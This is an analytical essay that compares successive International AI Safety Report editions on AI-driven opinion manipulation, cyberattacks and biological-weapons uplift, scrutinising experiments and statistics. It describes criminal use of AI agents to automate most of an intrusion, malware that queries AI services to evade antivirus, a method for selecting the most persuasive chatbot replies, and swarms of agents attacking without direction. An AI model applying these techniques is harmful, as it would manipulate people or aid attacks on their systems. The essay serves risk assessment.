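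The narrower scope explains the page count, but it doesn't explain the missing headline well. The 2026 section does report a development since January 2025, namely that fakes had become harder to tell from real media. That evidence came from capability tests, as did the evidence for biological weapons, which did make the list. The most likely reason for treating them differently is severity, but the severity of a common harm depends on how many people it reaches, and none of the three editions gives that figure.

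## Manipulation of public opinion: stronger laboratory results, little proof of effect

Attempts to sway public opinion are harder to assess than fraud or fake nudes, because people may never see a propaganda post, or may read it without changing their minds. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found in very large experiments that AI can persuade people, but evidence that it has changed an election or a public debate grew much more slowly.

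### From disinformation to influence

The section's title changed from "disinformation" in 2024 to "influence" in 2026 as its subject widened. In the interim edition, Bengio gave the example of deepfakes thought to have defamed politicians during several recent national elections. The 2025 section was still mainly about fake news and politics.

In the 2026 section, Bengio and colleagues also discuss advertisements inside chatbot conversations, AI sales agents, and customers who use AI to write complaints. One study they cite estimated that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves.

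Because its subject is wider, the 2026 edition distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. It describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest argument, so that people genuinely endorse their new belief. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart, and the section covers both. Its figures therefore measure how far people's opinions moved, not how much anyone deceived them. In one experiment, GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories, which many would call a benefit.

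The 2026 section has much less on how to detect AI-written text. The earlier editions described statistical tests for it at length, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also described their flaws, citing a study of seven detectors that often misclassified the work of non-native English writers as AI output. By 2026 the more pressing question was whether detection would help. Studies cited by Bengio and colleagues found that labelling content as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, and that people who knew a lot about AI were just as easy to deceive.

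### Where the evidence runs out

To affect society, a manipulation campaign has to produce content, get people to see it, change their beliefs and then change what they do, all on a large enough scale to matter. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a diagram of the stages from intent to impact. According to its caption, there is strong evidence that AI can create the content, but the evidence becomes sparse at later stages. The caption adds that this reflects gaps in research and doesn't prove that campaigns fail.

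Impact was already hard to measure before generative AI. The same edition cites a systematic review of 99 studies of fake news, of which only eight tried to measure direct impacts. Those eight generally found that the spread and consumption of fake news were limited and concentrated among particular groups of users. These results cast doubt on the idea that fake news had swung elections, but they are mostly about exposure and don't show how people would react if a campaign reached them.

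In an experiment new to the 2025 edition, participants judged AI-written fake news to be about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but they shared both at a similar rate of about 12%. The writers concluded that fabricated content of either kind "can easily go viral", which is more than the experiment can show. At a sharing rate of 12%, a story keeps spreading only if each share reaches more than eight new readers on average (1 / 0.12 ≈ 8.3). Participants also saw each story whether or not anyone would have sent it to them. The similar sharing rates do suggest that AI authorship did not make the stories more likely to be shared.

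In the same experiment, nearly 99% of participants failed at least once to identify AI-written fake news. This figure is weak evidence of gullibility, because almost everyone makes a mistake if the test is long enough. For example, someone who misses 40% of fakes and sees ten of them has a 99% chance of missing at least one.

### The distribution bottleneck

The interim and 2025 editions both report that some experts think AI matters less to propagandists than it seems to, because the hard part of a large campaign is distributing content and AI mainly makes content cheaper to produce. For example, a hypothetical campaign might spend $10,000 on writing posts and $90,000 on spreading them. The 2025 edition cites an estimate that language models can cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. That would save the campaign at most $7,000, enough to buy about 8% more distribution.

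Research on "cheapfakes", crude edits made without advanced AI, supports the argument. Bengio cited work suggesting that they might do as much harm as deepfakes, in which case the quality of a fake isn't what limits a campaign. Social media platforms can also reduce the reach of suspect posts through moderation and labels. However, their algorithms often favour content that provokes a reaction over accurate content, so a lie that gets noticed may spread further without paid promotion.

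The argument works best for outsiders who have to compete for attention on social media. It is weaker for chatbots, because someone who controls what a popular assistant tells its users already has their attention. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, up from 200 million a year earlier, and that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI conversations or use AI agents to sell products.

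### What the persuasion experiments found

In 2024, Bengio called persuasion through conversation "an underexplored frontier" and cited two experiments on it. The 2026 edition has a table of seven experiments on AI influence, chosen as a representative sample. One tested whether AI could cause people to make errors in their work. The other six measured changes in belief:

| Subject | Participants | Format | Shift with AI (points) | Shift with a human persuader (points) |
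|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Three-turn conversation | 16.5 | Not tested |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Written text | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Written text | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Conversation of two or more turns | 12 | Not tested |
| Posts written with AI suggestions | 1,506 | Five minutes of writing | 13 | Not tested |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation of two or more turns | 17 | 9 |

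The researchers measured these shifts in different ways, so the rows aren't directly comparable. AI did about as well as people at writing persuasive text. It was clearly better only on trivia, where few participants would have had strong convictions. Three of the six studies came out before 2025, so the evidence is older than it looks in the table. The interim edition had already described what appears to be the same conspiracy experiment, including the finding that the effect lasted two months.

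The largest experiment was a new one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. They only had to take two turns in the conversation, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

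The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and about 9 for Grok-3. The 12 points in the 2026 edition's table therefore seem to describe the best model, not a typical one. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

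People have worried that models will become more persuasive as they get larger. The 2026 edition reports that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. That figure comes from a subset of models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way. The increase was 1.6 points across all models, and there was no reliable increase among those that companies had refined with their own methods. Refinement after the initial training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

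The team trained a model to predict which replies would change a user's mind, then had a chatbot generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the most promising one. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Groups with little money could therefore gain access to persuasive AI.

Since 2024 the editions have discussed the fear of "microtargeting", in which a campaign adapts its message to what it knows about each person. That fear looks less serious after these experiments, in which giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points on average. The 2026 edition calls the evidence on personalisation mixed, because some other studies found gains of about 3 points.

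Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well than either. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This makes it harder to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, because someone who changes their mind after hearing 25 apparent facts may feel they have reasoned carefully, even if several are false.

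Several of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes up half of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and one co-author, Helen Margetts, is a senior adviser to the report. The asterisks in the reference list don't mark this connection, though it is no reason to distrust the results.

### From a survey answer to a vote

A shift of 12 points is a change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If everyone in a group moved from 25 to 37, they would all still disagree with the statement, but if everyone moved from 45 to 57, they would all switch from disagreeing to agreeing.

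Someone's opinion on one issue also doesn't reliably predict how they will vote. A person can be persuaded to support a party's housing policy and still vote against it because of its leader or record. The change in opinion may also fade before polling day. If a 12-point shift faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, only 4 or 5 points would remain after a month.

Experiments also guarantee participants' attention, which a real campaign would have to win. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept them on the page for at least 30 seconds. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, while others could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. Any difference between the two groups could come from the extra time or the chance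 to reply, as well as from the AI. Bengio and colleagues add that false beliefs have worse consequences in real life than in experiments, and that voters hear competing views.

Some of the differences could make real campaigns more persuasive than the experiments. The latest research in the 2026 edition suggests that people find AI more persuasive when they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways, which a nine-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot barely tests. An effect too small for most experiments to detect could also decide a close election.

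Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, went further by measuring behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

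The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. A change in the share of people who sign is easier to interpret than a change in points on a scale of agreement. Participants also became less likely to switch a donation from the organisation to another charity.

The researchers found no correlation between how much an approach changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. Instructions to provide information were among the best at changing attitudes, but in the second experiment they were the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. The comparison covered only 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and the eight strategies in the second, so it could have missed a modest correlation. Even so, the result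 is a reason for caution in predicting votes from the larger studies of opinion.

The increase in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If elections work the same way, AI might affect turnout more than vote choice. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI in this way may be getting people to engage with it at all, which is a version of the distribution argument.

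### Campaigns outside the laboratory

The 2026 edition describes the use of AI for manipulation in the real world as "documented but not yet widespread". Its references include studies of politics in Slovakia and Romania, a network of AI-driven accounts on X, and a state-backed disinformation campaign. Bengio and colleagues also cite two OpenAI reports, from October 2024 and June 2025, as evidence that people did not widely share the output of AI-powered influence operations. (An influence operation is an organised and often covert attempt to shape opinion.)

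The edition also states that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The source is a Meta post about the 2024 elections, so the figure covers one company's platforms in one year. It could be too low, because AI-written text is hard to recognise. It also counts items rather than views, although one widely seen fake could matter more than thousands that go unseen.

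Each company sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write but has a limited view of where the text goes. Meta can see how a post spreads but may not know which tool produced it. Neither has a full record of a campaign whose operators run an open-weight model on their own computers and post on someone else's platform. Both companies also have an interest in reporting that the problem is small.

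The same edition gives a more worrying assessment in its section on cyberattacks, where a table lists influence operations for comparison. The table describes their level as persistently high, with AI as a probable contributor, and quotes one company's assessment that AI use in such operations "has picked up aggressively". The two sections are compatible, because propagandists can adopt a tool quickly without persuading more people. Company reports are good evidence that propagandists have adopted AI, but poor evidence that it has made them more persuasive.

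### The liar's dividend

AI could damage public debate even if nobody believes a fake. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". It avoids the distribution bottleneck, because the liar doesn't have to produce or spread a fake. Warnings about deepfakes might make the excuse more believable.

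The interim and 2025 editions describe the liar's dividend as a possibility, without measuring how often people succeed in dismissing real evidence as fake. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds a more hopeful scenario in which people learn new ways to judge what is credible, as they did after the arrival of photo-editing software. The 2026 section on manipulation mentions the subject only in part of a sentence about the erosion of public trust and doesn't use the term. This coverage is surprisingly brief, since an effect on trust wouldn't show up in experiments that measure whether people believe a particular message.

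### The boundary with human autonomy

The 2026 edition has a new section on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. It covers some subjects that might have belonged with manipulation. The main one is AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships with their users. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* had a separate section on companions, covering possible relief from loneliness as well as emotional dependence and reported cases of self-harm.

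In the new section, under systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Some studies of AI companions link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it. The section also covers the possible loss of skills such as critical thinking, people's tendency to trust automated answers too readily, and the declining quality of the information around them.

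In principle, intent separates the two sections. A campaign that uses a companion chatbot to win votes is malicious use, while dependence on a chatbot that nobody planned belongs in the autonomy section. In practice the sections overlap, since both discuss dependence on companion apps and the experiment on writing with AI suggestions. Participants in that experiment adopted some of the opinions the model suggested, and fewer than 30% noticed its bias. The bias would affect a writer the same way whether someone had added it on purpose or it had come from the training data by accident.

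### More pages but no headline

The wording of the three editions became stronger on laboratory results, but much less so on effects in the real world.

| Edition | On persuasion in experiments | On use or impact in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | AI messages can "somewhat sway" readers | "still not well understood" |
| 2025 | "as persuasive as content generated by humans" | "no scientific consensus on the expected impact" |
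| 2026 | "at least as effective as non-expert human participants" | "documented but not yet widespread" |

The 2026 report gave manipulation of public opinion more space, partly because there were more experiments to describe and the subject had broadened. It didn't list manipulation among the key developments, partly because it still identified no campaign in which AI had clearly changed the outcome.

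It is harder to explain why the October 2025 update mentioned persuasion only in its introduction, because the experiments with 76,977 people had come out in July. The writers may have decided that better survey measurements of persuasion didn't change their view of the risk to the public. That would be defensible, but they gave biology a full section even though much of its evidence also came from tests.

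## Cyberattacks: from simple test exercises to documented criminal use

Hacking is easier to test than persuasion, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails. In May 2024 the evidence on AI and hacking came almost entirely from exercises, most of them simple. By February 2026 it also included reports of real attacks by criminals and by groups linked to governments, although many of these were AI companies' accounts of the misuse of their own products.

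### The steps of an attack

Most attacks on computer systems follow a similar sequence. The attacker chooses a target, studies it and looks for a way in, such as a software vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone bypass a program's security) or an employee who gives away a password. Once inside, the attacker tries to reach more of the network without anyone noticing, and finally steals data, causes damage or installs ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. One mistake can end the attempt, so an AI system that is good at a single step may still be unable to complete an attack.

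The table shows what each full edition thought AI could do at each step.

| Step | Interim edition, May 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a target | Can help automate the tricks that get information out of people | State-sponsored groups are exploring AI for this | Can identify targets under human direction |
| Finding a flaw | Basic exercises only | Some successes in real software, but older methods still dominate | Strong evidence of meaningful help |
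| Getting in and moving around | Can hack a very insecure website | Low to moderate success | Can probe networks in laboratories; did most of the work in one real intrusion, under human direction |
| A whole attack without help | Beyond existing models | No published system has done it | No reported case |

AI systems improved fastest at finding software flaws. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of public code that developers can use to train models. The systems improved less at other tasks. Breaking encryption, for example, takes precise numerical reasoning that they lacked in 2025.

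### How the wording changed

In 2024 Bengio found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that might tip the balance towards attackers. This did not rule out AI helping with simpler work, and the same section warned that AI could make individual hackers more skilled and reduce the number of experts an attack needs.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described attackers as "beginning to use" AI, which presented "growing but currently limited risks". A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were actively using it. Their introduction listed cybersecurity among the risks with "robust empirical evidence".

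These phrases describe different things, so they are not points on one scale. The 2024 statement is about what AI can automate, the 2025 one is about the size of the risk, and the 2026 statements are about whether attackers use AI and how good the evidence is. Evidence that attackers use AI can be strong even if AI makes little difference to the damage they do. Bengio and colleagues accept this at the start of their cyber section, where they call AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain. Later they are less careful and write that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale".

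The change between 2025 and 2026 was also smaller than the wording suggests. The January 2025 edition already reported that state-sponsored groups used AI to translate technical papers, analyse published flaws, write short programs and help malware (harmful software) avoid detection. The October 2025 update lists almost the same uses, but it includes criminals as well as state-linked groups and cites reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

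### The tests behind the January 2025 assessment

The largest jump in the January 2025 edition came from a test based on the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the contest. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, found 79% of the flaws in the test, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, found 21%. Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks ran the test separately from the contest, using its altered copy of Nginx, a widely used web server. Mavroudis has been a member of the writing group for every full edition of the report.

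The models in this test could read the program's source code, and the contest's organisers had planted flaws in it, so there was always something to find. A model succeeded if it produced an input that set off a flaw. A real attacker would still have to turn that flaw into a way of controlling the program, often without seeing the source code. The test covered only one program, so the results might not hold for others.

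Results were lower in the contest's own semifinal in August 2024. According to DARPA (2024), the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. The organisers had planted 59, according to Trail of Bits' slides on the results, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, so all the teams together found 37%. o1 may have done so much better than the 42 teams because it came out a month after the semifinal and the later test used only one of the contest's programs.

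Another measure was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player must get past a prepared system's defences and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, solved four of them (10%), and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved seven (17.5%). A difference of three exercises is too small to estimate the trend precisely. Without guidance, no model solved an exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

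Scores on exercises like these can overstate or understate a model's ability. Solutions to many old exercises are online, so a model may have seen them in training. But a near miss counts as a failure, even though a moderately skilled person could often correct it. An exercise also ends when the player finds the text, whereas a real intruder has to stay unnoticed in a network that wasn't designed to be solved.

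The 2025 edition's best evidence from real software came from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. It found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that no one else was known to have found, and the developers fixed it. DARPA also credits systems in the semifinal with finding a real SQLite bug. These discoveries show that AI could find flaws that human reviewers had missed, but they don't give a success rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many programs the systems searched without finding anything and how much of the work people did. Finding the flaws also didn't require using them against a defended target.

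The companies' own assessments were cautious. OpenAI reported that the success rate on its internal secondary-school-level exercises had risen from 20% to 43%, but it still rated o1 as low risk for cyber misuse. Google saw no improvement from Gemini 1.5 on its capture-the-flag tests. On this evidence, "growing but currently limited" was a fair description. The tests supported "growing", and "limited" was fair because of the 11-minute ceiling and because no published system had broken into a real network by itself.

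### What the 2025 evidence added

The October 2025 update cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. The agency uses that phrase for a probability of 95–100%. Even a slight gain in efficiency would make the forecast true. The agency had also observed that defenders sometimes had only days to repair a published flaw before attackers began to use it.

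The *International AI Safety Report* then states that AI systems can find and repair exploitable flaws and compete with top human teams in hacking contests. Two of the six sources it cites predate the January edition. One is a 2021 survey article, and the other is a set of tests that Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published in May 2024. In those tests, several models solved simple security challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. These results are a useful baseline for measuring later progress, but they don't support the claim about top human teams.

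In 2025, Anthropic's Claude finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a contest for secondary-school pupils, but didn't solve a single challenge in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals. Bengio and colleagues report both results and describe progress as uneven. They also chart rising scores on four benchmarks, including Cybench. The other three test whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software, exploit software automatically, and analyse how malware behaves. Malware analysis is mainly a defensive skill, so a higher score on that benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk of attacks.

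Tests before a model's release can also miss some of what it can do. A model's results depend partly on its "scaffolding", the software around it that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in stages. Bengio and colleagues cite outside teams, including the security company XBOW, that reportedly got better hacking results from some models than pre-release tests had. A low score may therefore reflect poor scaffolding, and an attacker with better scaffolding could do more with the same model.

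### Where the 77% figure comes from

According to the executive summary of the 2026 edition, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is the only test result in the summary's paragraph on cyberattacks, and it is wrong in several ways.

The figure comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that, in the original count, the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). These are combined totals for all seven systems. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to one of the systems, says they found the 77% "collectively". *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped to organise the contest, also gives 54 as the total for the competitors' systems. Each system may have found fewer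 than 54, since some flaws may have been found by only one team.

DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63 in an editor's note on *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raises the shares to 86% found and 68% repaired. So 77% is too low for the share that the seven systems found together, and none of these accounts gives it as the score of a single system.

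The October 2025 update and the main text of the 2026 cyber section correctly describe the flaws as synthetic but credit their discovery to "one AI system". The executive summary and the key points at the start of the cyber section don't mention that the organisers planted the flaws. Without that detail, nobody could check the claim, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains.

The list of key points adds that the agent's result put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That ranking can't be from this contest. *SoK*, a systematic study of the challenge by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), counts 42 teams in the semifinal and seven in the final, where every system had to work without human intervention. The writers may have merged two events, as the ranking could come from a 2025 study they cite by Petrov and Volkov of capture-the-flag contests in which AI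 teams competed with people.

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, with at least one found by every team. These discoveries are better evidence of practical value than the percentage.

But the organisers made the task easier than a real search. Zhang and colleagues say they supplied "harnesses", small programs that feed inputs to the software and show a system where to start. Five projects had no harness and were not scored. Most of the planted flaws were new variations on old ones. This prevented models from remembering the answers, but it may have made the flaws more familiar than those an attacker would hope to find.

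It is also hard to say how much of the success came from general-purpose AI. All seven teams used fuzzing, an older technique that sends a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong. Two relied on it alone to trigger flaws and used language models in a supporting role. Another team avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be enough if people first divided the work into small tasks. The results therefore measure what experts can build with AI more than what a chatbot can do for a beginner.

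### What company reports can establish

The 2026 edition relies heavily on companies' reports of misuse they have detected for its evidence of real attacks. In one such report, from November 2025, Anthropic said that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. The percentage measures effort, so it doesn't show how much of the skill came from AI. A person who does only 10% of the work may still make the decisions that determine whether an attack succeeds.

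Other reports describe more modest uses. Criminals sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people with less skill. Google's analysts found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running and uses the output to avoid antivirus software. This malware is easy to disrupt because the provider can close the attacker's account, and Bengio and colleagues considered the models of the time too large to build into the malware.

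Critics have good reasons to treat such reports cautiously. AI companies have an interest in publicity, and security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Outsiders usually can't examine the user accounts or conversations behind a report. A company may also attribute an attack to the wrong group. Even an accurate report of an attack doesn't show whether the attackers could have carried it out without AI.

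The reports are most credible on the narrow question of whether attackers use AI at all. A company that admits its product helped criminals gains publicity but also risks lawsuits and stricter regulation. Rival companies describe similar uses, and public bodies support the general picture. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported malicious language models on both the ordinary and the dark web in 2024, so the finding was not new when the October update cited it. The reports probably undercount misuse, because they miss attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

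The reports are much weaker evidence that AI has increased the damage. A table in the 2026 edition lists trends in 2024 and 2025 and AI's likely role in them. Its three rows on crime are summarised below.

| Activity | Trend | AI's likely part, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
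| Development of attacks | Increase | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

AI's clearest contribution is to phishing and deepfakes. The International AI Safety Report mentions these only for comparison, because its cyber section excludes attacks that rely purely on deceiving people. For the activities the section does cover, the report gives more weight to other causes. Part of the recorded increase may also reflect better detection. The phrase "robust empirical evidence" therefore fits AI's ability to find flaws and attackers' use of AI, but not the effect on victims.

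### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI that can find security flaws helps both attackers, who exploit them, and defenders, who fix them. All three full editions leave open which side will benefit more. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the most specific of the three, expects AI to favour attackers only if it automates tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers get access to the best AI and some defenders don't.

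The second condition could arise at a hospital with old equipment and a small security team, which may adopt AI defences slowly, or at an electricity company, which has to test new software before trusting it with the grid. Criminals don't have to meet any safety standard, and they can also use flaws in old code that nobody has checked with AI. Repairs also take time to install. Systems remained exposed to Heartbleed, a serious flaw made public in 2014, for weeks after the repair was available.

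The October 2025 update points out that an attack takes several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice it. This counts against the common argument that attackers have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. If an attack has six steps and the defender has a 10% chance of detecting each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If AI raises the chance of detection to 20% per step, that falls to 26% (0.8⁶). But if AI also lets the attacker try twice as many targets for the same money, the number of successful attacks hardly changes. The outcome depends on whether detection or the number of targets increases faster, and the tests in the editions measure neither.

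Defenders have some advantages. AI is better at finding flaws when it can read the source code, and a company can always read its own code. Attackers often can't, though both sides can read open-source code. Developers can also give trusted defenders early or exclusive access to their strongest tools, and some had begun to do so by 2025. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task. They repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, so finding flaws was only slightly easier than fixing them. Maintainers of real software also have to check that a repair doesn't break anything else, which takes longer.

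Restrictions on AI can hurt defenders. If a company trains its model to refuse every question about hacking, it also turns away people who are testing their own systems. Companies therefore try to detect suspicious accounts and patterns of use, though this doesn't work against someone running an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the balance between attackers and defenders will depend partly on choices about access, research funding and standards. That is reasonable, but better tests of AI can't settle a dispute that is partly about what governments and companies will do.

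### Whether AI can run a whole attack

The 2026 edition, whose evidence stops before December 2025, reported that AI systems could not reliably run long attacks without people. In tests, the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world.

This limit had already changed a lot. In 2024 Bengio reported that models seemed unable to carry out multi-step tasks that needed longer planning. By November 2025, if Anthropic's account is right, a model carrying out a real intrusion needed people to step in only at critical points. The 2026 edition's statement therefore describes the systems of 2025 and is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

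Running many agents at once might also make up for some of these weaknesses. If each of 500 agents had only a 1% chance of completing a difficult step, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because agents built on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes. Even so, tests of a single agent may underestimate what hundreds could do if they shared results.

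An attack of this kind would count as malicious use if criminals or governments directed the agents at a target, and as a malfunction if the agents attacked without anyone directing them to. How soon criminals could mount one depends on whether they can get capable enough models and afford to run so many copies.

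## Biological weapons: from "no strong evidence" to precautionary safeguards

None of the five publications describes a biological attack in which the attackers used AI, so their assessments rely on tests of what models know and a few experiments on whether that knowledge helps anyone. Their warnings nevertheless grew stronger. The May 2024 interim report found "no strong evidence" that the systems of the time posed this risk. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons. By October 2025, developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

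Some of the apparent rise in risk came from a change in the burden of proof. In 2024 the report's writers asked whether anyone had shown that AI helps people make biological weapons, while in 2025 the companies asked whether anyone had shown that it doesn't. The answer to both questions can be no, because a lack of strong evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. Test results are needed to judge how much of the rise was real.

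### The uplift studies behind the 2024 wording

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with existing resources such as the internet. In the interim edition, Bengio called the evidence on uplift mixed and cited work by OpenAI and by RAND, an American research institute.

Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) recruited 100 people for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, the average accuracy of the answers was 0.88 points higher with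 GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Average completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), about a dozen small teams played terrorists and spent several weeks planning an attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups.

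Both studies measured what people wrote. As Bengio pointed out, nobody had yet tested whether AI helped people with practical work in a laboratory.

### Why a null result proved little

A small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of people can write a workable plan using only the internet, and AI doubles that to 20%. With 25 people in each group, roughly as many as in each group of biologists who worked with or without GPT-4, an average of two or three would succeed without AI and five with it. Gaps of that size often arise by chance, so researchers would find a statistically significant difference less than a fifth of the time. To find one 80% of the time, they would need about 200 people in each group.

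All four of the differences above in OpenAI's results favoured the people with GPT-4, which could reflect a small real benefit or luck. The interim edition questions in a footnote whether statistical significance is the right measure of a model's risk. Significance shows whether an effect can be distinguished from chance, but a government needs to know whether the effect is big enough to matter, and nobody had agreed how much extra help would be dangerous.

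The null results were good evidence against a very large effect on planning, at least for the models of 2023. If GPT-4 had raised the success rate from 10% to 80%, even a study with 25 people per group would almost certainly have detected it. The results provided little evidence about a modest effect and none about later models.

"No strong evidence" was therefore a fair description. Elsewhere in the section, Bengio went a little further, writing that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The word "clear" makes this defensible, but a hurried reader could easily take the sentence as reassurance, and two small studies of written answers were not enough to support that. He also warned in the same passage that future threats were hard to rule out, the phrase that dominated the debate in 2025.

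### OpenAI's o1 and the "medium" rating

The main new evidence in January 2025 came from OpenAI's tests of o1. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to those written by PhD experts 72% of the time. o1 also provided details that the evaluators could not find online. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. The model also identified 73% of errors in laboratory plans, up from 57%.

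OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". It still released the model, because its rules at the time allowed release if the risk was rated "medium" with safeguards in place, but not if it was rated "high".

These results are an advance on 2024, but they don't show whether the plans would work. A preference rate measures only how often evaluators preferred one plan to another, so one side could win 72% of the comparisons even if every plan would fail in practice. The evaluators had to judge the plans on paper because nobody could responsibly carry them out. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that o1's laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so a person who followed them might have been harmed before producing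 anything.

OpenAI did not test how useful o1 was to novices. Yet the edition's summary of the section states that AI lowers barriers "for both novices and experts", then adds that the practical value for novices is uncertain. The evidence on novices came mainly from tests in which chatbots helped people assemble public information faster than with the internet alone. This is a kind of uplift, but it matters much less if people can't do the laboratory work that comes afterwards.

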